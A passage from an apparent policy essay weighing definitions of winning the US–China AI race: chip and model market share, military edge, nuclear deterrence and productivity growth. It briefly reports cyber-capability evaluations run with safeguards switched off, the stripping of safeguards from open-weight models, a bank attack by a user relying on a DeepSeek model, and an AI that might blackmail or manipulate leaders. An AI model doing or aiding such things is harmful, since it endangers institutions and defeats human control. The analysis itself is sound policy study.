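| New chips | Huawei's 2026 output of processing power is 4% of Nvidia's | Anthropic | US | Which models the chips run |
| High-end compute | About 75% is in the US or belongs to American cloud companies; China has about 15% | Kahl | US | Who rents it |
| Tokens | Chinese models dominate OpenRouter's rankings | The News | China | Requests sent straight to a developer, and models on private servers |
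| Downloads | Chinese models have passed American ones on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | Brookings | China | Closed models, which nobody can download |
| Derived models | Qwen has more than 100,000 on Hugging Face, the most of any family | Luong | China | Whether anyone uses them |
| Revenue from models | American companies earn far more | Brookings | US | Free use |

If "American technology" means chips that American companies designed, America is already well past Sacks's 80% threshold. Even if China's other chipmakers together matched Huawei, American designs would provide more than 90% of the new processing power. If it means machines that America owns or hosts, America is about five percentage points short on Kahl's figures. If China keeps 15% of the world's compute and uses only its own technology there, America would need about 94% of the rest to reach 80%.

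China is already replacing American chips at home. Chan cites figures showing that Chinese chips took nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, about half of them from Huawei. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had 90% or more. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, though Chinese factories still struggle to produce advanced chips in quantity. American companies could therefore lose much of the Chinese market before Chinese companies have many chips to export.

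Token share and revenue share can point to different winners. Suppose American models cost $10 per million tokens and Chinese models cost $1, and customers use Chinese models for 80% of their tokens. The Chinese companies would collect 29% of the revenue. Token share is a better guide to whose models people rely on, while revenue share is a better guide to who can afford to build the next data centre.

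Downloads are a poor substitute for either. A student may download twenty models and never use them, while a large company can serve millions of people with a model it downloaded once. Those people don't appear in any count of Chinese AI users, because most of them don't know whose model they're using.

### A Chinese model on American chips in Malaysia

Suppose an American software company downloads a Chinese open-weight model, tunes it for its own customers and runs it on Nvidia chips in Malaysia. Anysphere, the American company behind the Cursor coding tool, has already done something close to this. It built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot and sold it under its own name. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), this became public only when an independent developer identified the original model.

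Sacks would have to count the Malaysian case as a win, because the chips are American. By Krishnan's definition, America supplies two of the three layers, or perhaps all three if enough tuning makes a model American. Almost all the money goes to the software company, the data centre and Nvidia, and the Chinese developer may receive nothing. But that developer chose what the model learned first, and its choices may still affect the answers customers get.

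Sacks's test gives the same result if a Chinese lab rents the same chips to train its next model, because they are still American compute, but the US government treats that case differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts exports to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt from the five-country requirement if they report on their chips.

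*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported on the new rule on 16 November, the same day that Commerce named its 33 export groups. The department was promoting and restricting sales at the same time, which makes sense only if some American chips abroad are worth more to America than others. A country's share of compute is therefore an incomplete measure of winning unless we also know who uses that compute.

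In the original Malaysian case, Washington could block the next shipment of chips and the Chinese developer could withhold its next model, but neither could easily take away what the software company already had.

### Chinese models inside American companies

On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China published a joint investigation of American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, concluded that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best models. They found no American open-weight model that offered the same combination of price and performance.

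Most of the details come from three companies, which supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. According to IANS, Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and one of them summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls daily. DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer, so a comparison of sales would not include this use.

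Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, especially as Airbnb's chief executive had already spoken publicly about relying on Qwen. The committees say much of the use is hard to track. They propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help buyers and give researchers a better measure of share than downloads.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012, but phone companies, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen think the problem could be worse with AI, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products, where it is harder to find than a radio on a tower.

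DoorDash's evidence weakens the comparison with phone networks. The company told the committees that it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, though replacing one that it had embedded in a larger system could take six months. A phone company can't replace its radio towers that fast. Running the models on American servers also greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China, as the committees acknowledge. The committees have a stronger case about risks that buyers can't see, such as a weakness that ordinary tests miss.

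The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and high-risk operations in critical infrastructure. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who called the inquiry political and warned that such actions would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but the point about costs follows from the committees' own finding that American developers offer nothing comparable. To address this, the chairmen propose a national effort to build American open-weight models. However, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August the White House left open-weight AI off its list of 15 critical technologies.

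### Does market share last?

Supplying most of the world's AI is a bigger victory if customers can't easily switch suppliers. Advocates expect market share to bring lasting power because it could make a supplier's technology the standard, fund further research, leave other countries afraid of losing access, and influence what people read and believe.

Jason Furman doubts that customers will stay with the same AI provider. He told Sweet that very strong network effects helped Google and Meta dominate search and social networking, because each new user made the service more valuable to the others. But someone who uses Claude loses nothing when a friend uses ChatGPT, and switching between them has so far been fairly easy. Furman therefore thinks it far from certain that a few AI companies will take most of the market. DoorDash's experience suggests that he is right about many business uses as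 well as chatbots.

His argument applies less well to chips. Programmers write much of their AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving it to other chips takes work. Chan notes that Huawei has made its newest chips more compatible with CUDA so that Chinese developers can switch more easily, which suggests that the difficulty of switching had been an obstacle. Data centres also last for years. America is therefore strongest in chips, the layer customers are slowest to leave, while China is strongest in the layer they can leave fastest.

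Chinese developers could still benefit from being popular. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, and better models attract more users. In a second loop, factories, logistics networks and robots that use Chinese AI generate data for improving it. The first loop is probably weaker for downloaded models than for an online service. When Airbnb runs Qwen on its own servers, Alibaba doesn't automatically receive money or data. But it gains if outside programmers publish improvements, or if engineers who know Qwen later become paying customers.

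Revenue is a clearer advantage, and it favours the United States. American companies can put income from closed models into research and data centres. The House committees found that leading Chinese developers were making heavy losses and relied on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing power. Beijing may be willing to pay for market share for a long time, but market share held at a loss becomes a victory only if it later brings in income or influence.

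The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that dependence on Chinese AI gives the Communist Party leverage and spreads the Party's ideology and the models' security weaknesses into other countries' systems. The leverage is limited as long as customers hold the weights, because a model on a company's own servers keeps working after a dispute with Beijing. It grows if customers need every new version. The committees note that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

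Influence over information may last longer, because it doesn't depend on customers being unable to switch. A slanted answer about Taiwan could matter in a school or a newsroom, though it won't affect a food delivery. People there won't replace the model if they don't know where it came from. Companies can retrain a model to remove a bias once they find it, but they are less likely to look for one in a product with an American name.

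Many customers would prefer not to depend on foreign suppliers, and China is the largest example. It was a huge market for Nvidia until American export controls made the supply unreliable. By September 2025, Axios reported, Beijing had told its technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's chips. Smaller countries can't build a whole AI stack, but they can use American and Chinese models side by side or keep downloaded models on their own machines.

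Market share is a misleading measure of power. A government that runs Qwen on Nvidia chips counts toward China's share of models and America's share of chips. It may have chosen Qwen because no foreign company can switch it off, and it may keep an American model ready as a replacement. America still has some leverage over such a government through chips, but neither country has much through models.

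### Sell widely, price low, release the weights

A country that defines winning this way should sell to almost everyone and keep its prices low. The consultancy American Global Strategies (2026) argues that America must win on quantity and price as well as performance. It says success doesn't depend on slowing China down, and that export controls on general-purpose AI may no longer be useful. On this view, when Washington blocks a sale, the customer buys from Huawei instead.

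Krishnan applied the same reasoning to China itself at the Axios event in September 2025. Earlier that afternoon, Amodei had argued that selling American chips to China undermines America's market share, because the chips help Chinese companies build better models. Krishnan countered that the sales take revenue from Huawei, which then has less to spend on catching up. Both effects are real, so a policy that protects America's share of chips can reduce its share of models. Their exchange came before Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. Axios also saw an inconsistency in Washington's demand for a cut of Nvidia's sales to China, since if money helps Chinese companies improve, it would help Nvidia too.

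American companies don't all gain from the same strategy. Nvidia can sell chips to people who run any model, so a popular free model from China may increase its sales, but the same model takes business from OpenAI and Anthropic, which charge for access. Releasing an American open-weight model of equal quality would win back users, but its maker would be giving away something it could have sold. Chan suggests that the government might have to offer developers financial or other incentives to release one.

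Selling and releasing AI widely also gives more people access to powerful systems, and the supplier can't recall them. The House committees cite a September 2026 finding by an American developer that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools by itself about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had thought Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Anyone with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power can remove the safeguards from a model whose weights are public.

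Around the end of September, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. Public reports cited by the committees say the attacker used an open-source hacking tool from China with a DeepSeek model. This was a crime by a user, not a Chinese plan, but it shows that a strategy of maximum distribution may harm institutions whether or not they ever chose the supplier's models. An American open-weight model with the same abilities would have carried the same risk.

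Chips spread more slowly, and a government can stop the next delivery, so they are a better source of leverage and a more obvious threat. Under the November rule, Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the possible penalties include import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. Washington sees this as enforcement, but a minister in Kuala Lumpur might see a reason to find a second supplier. Beijing would face the same problem if it restricted its best models. Leverage from market share is useful mainly as long as the supplier rarely uses it, because each use encourages customers to reduce their dependence on that supplier.

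### How much risk a share justifies

A country has less reason to risk disaster by hurrying when the loser keeps part of the prize, as the earlier example showed. In that example, careful development carried a 2% chance of disaster, and hurrying raised a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%. Suppose the winner gets 80% of the market and the loser 20%, as in Sacks's two tests.

The careful path is still worth 47. Hurrying is worth 62 − 162*d*, where *d* is the chance of disaster, so hurrying is better only if *d* is below about 9%. That limit was 30% when the winner would dominate the world. Even 9% is too high if a disaster would be worse than winning the whole market would be good. If disaster were ten times worse, the limit would fall to about 3%, barely above the careful path's own risk of disaster. It would fall further if the loser could win customers back later, which is likely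 if Furman is right about switching.

A country that loses AI customers can wait to win them back, but a company may feel more pressure to release its next model quickly. If its customers can switch in an afternoon, spending an extra month on tests may lose them to its nearest competitor, often from the same country. Low prices add to the pressure by leaving less money for testing. The company also doesn't bear all the losses if someone uses its model to rob a bank.

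Commercial haste of this kind is more likely to produce a long series of small gambles than one enormous one. Each new model would be a little more dangerous than the last, and nobody could withdraw the open ones. Buyers could push companies toward safety. Chan says that investigators have found Chinese models worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety rules, and the Commerce Department advertises American AI as "trusted". If banks and governments asked for proof of safety, companies could gain market share by making their models safer. But buyers mostly want protection from harm to themselves, and Airbnb and DoorDash chose Chinese models despite the warnings. Washington could use the export programme to ask companies for more, by reserving faster reviews and help with financing for those that let outsiders test their models before release.

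## Winning as a military edge

A military edge in AI is harder to check than market share or a benchmark score, because an army that chose the wrong AI might find out only in a war, when it would be too late to change suppliers. People use the phrase "military edge" for three claims of very different size.

The modest claim is that one country's armed forces have better AI and use it better. Alexandr Wang's goal of being the fastest to bring new technology into war-fighting is an example. A larger claim is that AI would decide the outcome of a particular conflict, most often a war over Taiwan. The largest is that AI would let one country destroy or block the other's nuclear weapons, which would come close to a decisive strategic advantage.

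| Claim | What would count as winning | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Better AI in the armed forces | Units work faster or more accurately than the rival's | Trials of similar units with and without AI, with the failures reported |
| An advantage over Taiwan | China could take the island, or America and Taiwan could stop it | Exercises against an opponent who adapts, plus counts of missiles, drones and ships |
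| Cancelling the nuclear deterrent | The rival could no longer retaliate | Proof that an attacker could stop nearly every weapon at once, which no peacetime test could give |

Success at the modest level is weak evidence for the larger claims, because an army that writes its reports twice as fast can still run out of missiles in a week.

### From a better model to a better force

Suppose American models are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, but the Pentagon takes a year to put a new model into service and China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) takes a month. American forces will be using year-old models. Chinese forces will be using models as good as America's best from nine months ago, so they will be three months ahead.

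Before a new model can change how armed forces fight, they need access to it, including on classified networks. They also have to buy it, connect it to their data and weapons, and train people to use it. Commanders then have to change their doctrine, the accepted way of fighting, to suit what it can do. Kahl and Mitre think America has trouble from the start, because its national security agencies don't get the latest models early and have a culture that resists change. According to *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, also thinks the department has used too little AI.

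The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to shorten all of these steps in a strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026). The department wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release, and will make this a main test when it chooses suppliers. Contracts must allow "any lawful use", so that a company's own rules can't limit what the armed forces do with its model. Officials who refuse to give the department's AI office data must justify the refusal within seven days. For training, the department offers commercial models to its three million soldiers and civilians through GenAI.mil, which it launched in December, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. To change doctrine, Hegseth ordered a funding review for any exercise that doesn't use AI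 meaningfully.

He also started seven projects to set the pace. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technologists to find new ways to fight with and against AI. Agent Network develops AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons in hours instead of years.

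Hegseth says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and listed testing and certification among the areas where he wants obstacles removed. He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

Delay has risks too, since old equipment and tired staff officers also make mistakes. But Hegseth doesn't say how unreliable a system must be before its deployment should be delayed. The measures he orders cover how fast units deploy AI, how much they use it, how it affects their missions and whether models are "objective", but none directly covers how often it fails. Usage and mission impact will largely decide future funding, so a programme manager has a clearer reason to spread a system than to look for its faults. Frequent updates also make training harder,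 because crews have to relearn where each new model goes wrong.

Chinese military writers call their goal "intelligentized" warfare, the stage after mechanisation and the networking of forces, in which AI helps to find targets, make decisions and control unmanned weapons. According to Anthropic, PLA strategists see it as their way to catch up with the American military and eventually pass it. The company says the PLA already buys commercial Chinese models and has deployed DeepSeek's to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and support cyberattacks. This is evidence that the PLA uses the models, but it doesn't show how well they work, and it comes from a company that wants tighter chip controls. It suggests that the PLA can find a model useful even if it isn't the best in the world.

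No published figures show which military is ahead. Hegseth claims that America already leads its adversaries in military use of AI, while Kahl and Mitre think China's system for moving commercial technology into its armed forces gives it a structural advantage.

The speed of adoption is also in dispute. Anthropic expects a government to deploy a newly capable model in "weeks, not years". The Stanford political scientist James Fearon (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, expects long delays. He argues that even a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions that people will disagree about. Both could be right about different weapons, since better software for spotting targets can reach existing drones overnight, while a new kind of drone has to be manufactured. Fearon thinks the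 biggest military gain may go to the country that uses AI to make its arms industry far more productive, and that this will depend more on government and society than on the AI.

### Cyberattack, where a few months may be enough

A model that finds an unknown flaw in widely used software gives its owner a way into other people's computers until someone else finds and fixes the flaw. Because a cyberattack also requires no manufacturing, a lead of a few months could be long enough to do serious damage, or to prevent it. When Mythos Preview showed this ability in April 2026, a Chinese security analyst quoted by Anthropic compared it to "a fully automatic Gatling gun" and China's own tools to swords.

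The clearest public comparison of the two countries' models is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart (CAISI) published it on 23 July, a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3.

One of their tests, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model is given each flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, with credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for this work. But most of the value for an attacker is in the final stage, which Kimi K3 didn't reach on any of the 41 flaws, while the best models reached it on 20 on average.

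The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most successful models finished it in six and seven.

An attacker who can keep trying may succeed even with a model that usually fails. If each attempt is independent, Kimi K3, which succeeds once in ten attempts, would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success, and a model that succeeds seven times in ten would need two. In the simulation, extra attempts use only computing time, since there are no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. On a real military network, the first failure might alert the defenders and end the attack. The American advantage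 is therefore probably larger against well-defended targets than the average number of steps indicates.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it a way in. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure what those models could do at full ability. This suits a military comparison because a government may be able to get versions that the public can't. The testers based their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

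The lead may also have been short, since within five months Z.ai's newest model reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building attack tools. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November that American labs had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is a good reason to want a lead if defenders use the extra months to repair their software. A five-month lead gives a country little protection if its power companies and hospitals take a year to install repairs.

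Cyber weapons could also make commanders more cautious. Fearon points out that an army can't be sure whether hackers have already got into its systems, so it should have less confidence in any complicated operation. He thinks this doubt could slightly favour peace if both sides have it. A country that could clear every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's would briefly have a large advantage, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic.

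### A war over Taiwan

China might use such an advantage to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Chinese missiles already threaten American bases and ships there, and Fearon thinks better targeting could increase the threat. America could rely more on submarines, bombers and truck-mounted launchers, which are hard to find, but the change would take time. In this case, having the technology a year earlier could matter a great deal.

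Fearon guesses that AI will help defenders more than attackers once both sides have capable systems. An attacker has to move in the open to take territory, and better surveillance makes moving forces easier to hit. If he is right, Taiwan should benefit, because an invasion fleet would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of sea. But the defenders' missiles and drones would first have to survive China's opening strikes. In recent wars, drones have helped both attackers, as when Azerbaijan conquered Nagorno-Karabakh, and defenders, as when Ukraine held up the Russian advance.

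The two countries need different edges, because China would have to take Taiwan and hold it, while America and Taiwan would win if the invasion failed. A lead of some number of months in model quality therefore can't define victory. An American planner needs to know whether an invasion would fail in a particular year, given the ships, missiles and trained crews each side would have by then. AI is only one factor in that outcome, and its contribution would be hard to measure even after a war.

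### Could AI cancel the nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon argues that this has made ordinary measures of strength much less important. North Korea's population is 7% of America's and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. That wouldn't change even if AI made America's economy and arms industry grow enormously.

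To escape this situation, a country would need a first strike that destroyed all the enemy's nuclear weapons or a defence that stopped them all. Fearon thinks neither is likely, no matter how capable the AI is.

A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, without a realistic rehearsal. An attacker with an independent 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons would destroy all of them only about 13% of the time. At 99.9% each, at least one weapon would still survive about 18% of the time, and one could be enough to destroy a city. Failures might also be linked, since a single error in how the AI recognizes hidden launchers could leave dozens of weapons intact.

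The defender can also make the attacker's task harder. It can build decoys, which the researcher Edward Geist thinks could make the problem too complex for any computer. It can hide weapons on the seabed or in the enemy's own country. Russia has developed Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. If AI made the oceans transparent, countries could move their missile submarines to large lakes, such as Superior and Baikal. They can guard against hackers by cutting nuclear systems off from outside networks and using printed tables of codes.

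A perfect missile shield would face similar problems. Attackers could use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle in small bombs along drug-trafficking routes. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. He concedes that an AI able to brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders could defeat all these precautions, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the country's five worst problems.

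The countermeasures Fearon describes take time, and a fast enough advance might weaken the old deterrent before the new one was ready. China has fewer nuclear weapons than America and so less margin for error. But the attacker would face delays too, because it would have to build sensors and missiles. A cyberattack would be quicker, but its effects might not last, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Fearon gives a convincing reason to doubt that any government could be confident in a first strike.

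Rendall and colleagues reply that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Suppose a government expects no loss if neither side strikes, a loss of 100 if the enemy strikes first, and a loss of 90 if it strikes first itself, because many of the enemy's weapons would survive. It should wait unless it thinks an enemy attack is more than 90% likely. If it comes to believe, rightly or wrongly, that AI would cut its losses from striking first to 40, that threshold drops to 40%. If the enemy knows about this belief, it has more reason to strike first as well.

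A frightened government might also hand decisions to machines. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a nuclear launch, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Miles Brundage, in the same volume as Fearon's chapter, warns of a "flash war", named after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on both sides would react to each other and cause serious harm before anyone understood what was happening. Hotlines might be too slow to stop it. In the Cold War, the superpowers had years to work out how to manage such dangers, but Brundage expects AI to change the military balance within weeks or months.

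Fearon accepts part of this. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, but sees more danger in a crisis where each side fears the other will attack. He recommends making retaliatory forces harder to destroy. A government that tries to cancel its rival's deterrent therefore puts itself in more danger well before it could succeed, and it may never succeed.

### Field quickly, classify, deny

A government that wants a military edge should put good models into service quickly, keep its best methods secret and stop its rival from getting the same technology. Hegseth's strategy covers rapid deployment, and he placed some of its special projects in classified annexes. Secrecy protects a cyber weapon because a defender who learns of the flaw it exploits can repair that flaw. But a weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, and fewer independent experts can look for faults in a secret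 system.

Chip controls are again the main tool for denial. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own supply. Controls can limit how many large models China trains and how widely its armed forces use them, but they do much less to restrict a DeepSeek model that already helps to steer a swarm.

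How much risk the edge justifies depends on which of the three claims is true. In the earlier example, a country that would dominate the world by winning could accept a 30% chance of disaster. If Fearon is right, such dominance is mostly out of reach, and the winner would get only a lead that needs constant renewal or a better chance in one war, neither of which justifies a risk close to 30%. A country fighting for survival might still accept an unreliable weapon that it would reject in peacetime, when a malfunction could start the war the weapon was supposed to deter. Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks as if America were at war ignores this difference.

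Unreliable AI also harms its user first. It can fire on friendly troops, reveal plans to an enemy who has learned to manipulate it, or provoke a fight that nobody ordered. A targeting system that works twice as fast as the enemy's gives no advantage if commanders switch it off after its first serious mistake. So reliability is part of the edge, and testing can add to that edge even though it takes time.

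### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". ("SI" is the administration's name for AI.) Later in the interview he described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the narrower one might not.

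The agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement will work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

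An earlier promise was narrower but clearer. In Lima in November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to sign a non-binding declaration in Seoul on human control of nuclear weapons (Fortune, 2024). The White House put the Lima agreement in a written statement, and China's official summary echoed it, according to a Reuters story in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The 2026 agreement would cover far more decisions, but it has no common text to hold either side to.

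In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such a channel could help after a malfunction if officials on both sides have time to use it.

Time matters for human control as well. Suppose an AI warning system checks for an attack every minute and gives one false alarm in 10,000 checks, or about one a week. If an officer reviews each alarm and catches 99% of the false ones, one will get through about every two years. If the officer learns to trust the system, or has only seconds to decide, and catches 90%, one will get through about every ten weeks. Both cases involve a human, so an agreement that made war less likely would also have to cover how long that person has to decide and what they can check.

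## Winning as faster productivity growth

Fearon suspects that the biggest military gain will go to the country with the more productive arms industry. If so, the rest of the economy may matter even more. Productivity is output divided by the labour used to produce it. If an AI scheduling tool lets a bakery make 110 loaves in the ten hours of labour that used to produce 100, its productivity rises by 10%. A country wins by this definition if AI raises its productivity more than its rival's over a stated period, such as ten years, though RAND, the definition's leading advocate, refers only to the long run.

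The definition has to be limited to growth from AI, because otherwise China would have been winning for decades. Its output per worker has grown much faster than America's, mainly because Chinese firms started far behind and could adopt machines and methods others had already developed. The country with the higher growth rate can also gain less in money. If an American worker produces $100 of goods an hour and a Chinese worker $25, 2% growth adds $2 in America, while 5% growth adds $1.25 in China.

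### Ding's theory of how great powers rise

The historical case for this definition comes from political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 book on technology and great powers. A general-purpose technology is one that most industries can use, such as electricity. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he explains that technologies matter only once they reach their potential users, which for a general-purpose technology include nearly every sector of the economy.

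Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that countries rise by dominating a few new industries, such as cotton, chemicals, cars or electronics, and profiting from being first. Wellisz's review for the IMF, *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), summarises Ding's alternative as the claim that adoption of technology across many sectors drives long-run growth and determines which nations become prominent.

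Ding's first case is Britain in the Industrial Revolution. He attributes its rise to the gradual spread of machinery through many industries, rather than to the cotton mills that usually get the credit. France had excellent scientists but fewer mechanics who could build, install and repair machines. In the decades before the First World War, the United States overtook Britain in productivity, even though Germany led the world in chemicals. American factories used machine tools to make interchangeable parts, first for guns and later for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. American colleges also trained large numbers of mechanical engineers.

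The third case is Japan, which many Americans in the 1980s expected to overtake the United States because its companies dominated consumer electronics and memory chips. Ding argues that America kept its lead because computers spread through more of its economy, helped by universities that trained far more software engineers. In each case, the successful country had a broad base of competent engineers, which mattered more than having the best inventors.

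Three cases are not many, and each has other explanations. Britain had cheap coal, colonies and a dominant navy. America had a huge home market, and Japan's growth slumped after property and share prices collapsed. Ding concedes part of this. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he wasn't trying to explain Britain's rise as a whole, only how technology produced British leadership, if technology drove it. With computers, it is also hard to separate invention from diffusion, because American companies invented much of what America then adopted.

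The theory explains wealth better than it explains military power. America became the most productive large economy long before it had a comparably strong army. Germany's lead in chemicals mattered a great deal in the First World War, because its factories could make nitrates for explosives after a blockade cut off imports from Chile. Even if Ding is right about the next fifty years, a government that expects a war within five years has reason to worry about a few leading industries.

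### A better model or a wider reach

Suppose country A's AI raises output by 10% wherever people use it, but reaches only 20% of the economy. Country B's AI raises output by 7% and reaches 50%. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall gain of 2% for A and 3.5% for B. To catch up, A would have to extend its AI to 35% of its economy.

B's model may be as good as A's despite the lower figure, because firms tend to adopt a technology first where it helps most. B's AI might add 10% in the first fifth of the economy, as A's does, and 5% in the next 30%. That also produces an overall gain of 3.5% and an average of 7% where people use it. A falling average can therefore mean that AI is spreading to harder jobs.

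The result can reverse if A's model can do something valuable that B's can't do at all. Suppose only A's model can automate scientific research, and the inventions add 0.3 percentage points a year to A's growth. B starts 1.5 points ahead, so A would overtake it in about five years. But new drugs, materials and production methods seldom stay in one country. If B can copy each invention after two years, A's research gives it an advantage of at most about 0.6 points, and B stays ahead. A wins only if it can delay B's copying by more than about five years.

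Jason Furman, who expects the two countries to copy each other's discoveries, would presumably bet on B. That bet looks worse if AI automates AI research, because the feedback loop that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss could make A's 0.3 points grow every year. This is the biggest uncertainty in the case for diffusion, and Ding's history offers little guidance on it because electricity and machine tools couldn't do research.

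### Little to measure so far

Neither country's official productivity statistics separate AI's contribution from other factors, so researchers have to ask companies. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. One likely reason is that the executives used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average.

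The same executives expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under half a percentage point a year. They answered before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026, so their forecast may be too low. It also comes from managers, many of whom had just said they couldn't see any effect.

AI has had a more visible effect on American growth through construction. According to CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, American GDP grew by only 0.1% in the first half of 2025 excluding information-processing equipment and software, a category that includes much of the spending on data centres. This comparison measures spending on building AI, and would be the same if nobody ever used the data centres. It also exaggerates AI's contribution, because America imports much of the equipment and statisticians subtract imports when calculating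 GDP.

Surveys in China, though much smaller, show a similar mix of spending and doubt. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (September 2026) describes a Deloitte China survey of 205 executives, almost half of whom thought the returns on AI were below expectations. Many couldn't clearly calculate the return. Six weeks later, Yicai Global's *Most Chinese Firms Are Willing to Hike AI Investment, Accenture Survey Says* reported that 57% of firms in a survey of 200 executives would put new money into AI.

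Nobody can yet say which country is gaining more productivity from AI. Executives report small gains, and no study has measured them the same way in both countries.

### Why adoption rates are hard to compare

Adoption is the usual proxy for productivity, but CSIS shows that measures of adoption differ widely. It compares a survey by the software company SAS and the research firm Coleman Parkes, another by the consultancy McKinsey, and an estimate by Microsoft's AI Economy Institute.

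| Source | Who uses AI | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Survey respondents | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | People of working age | 15.4% | 26.3% |

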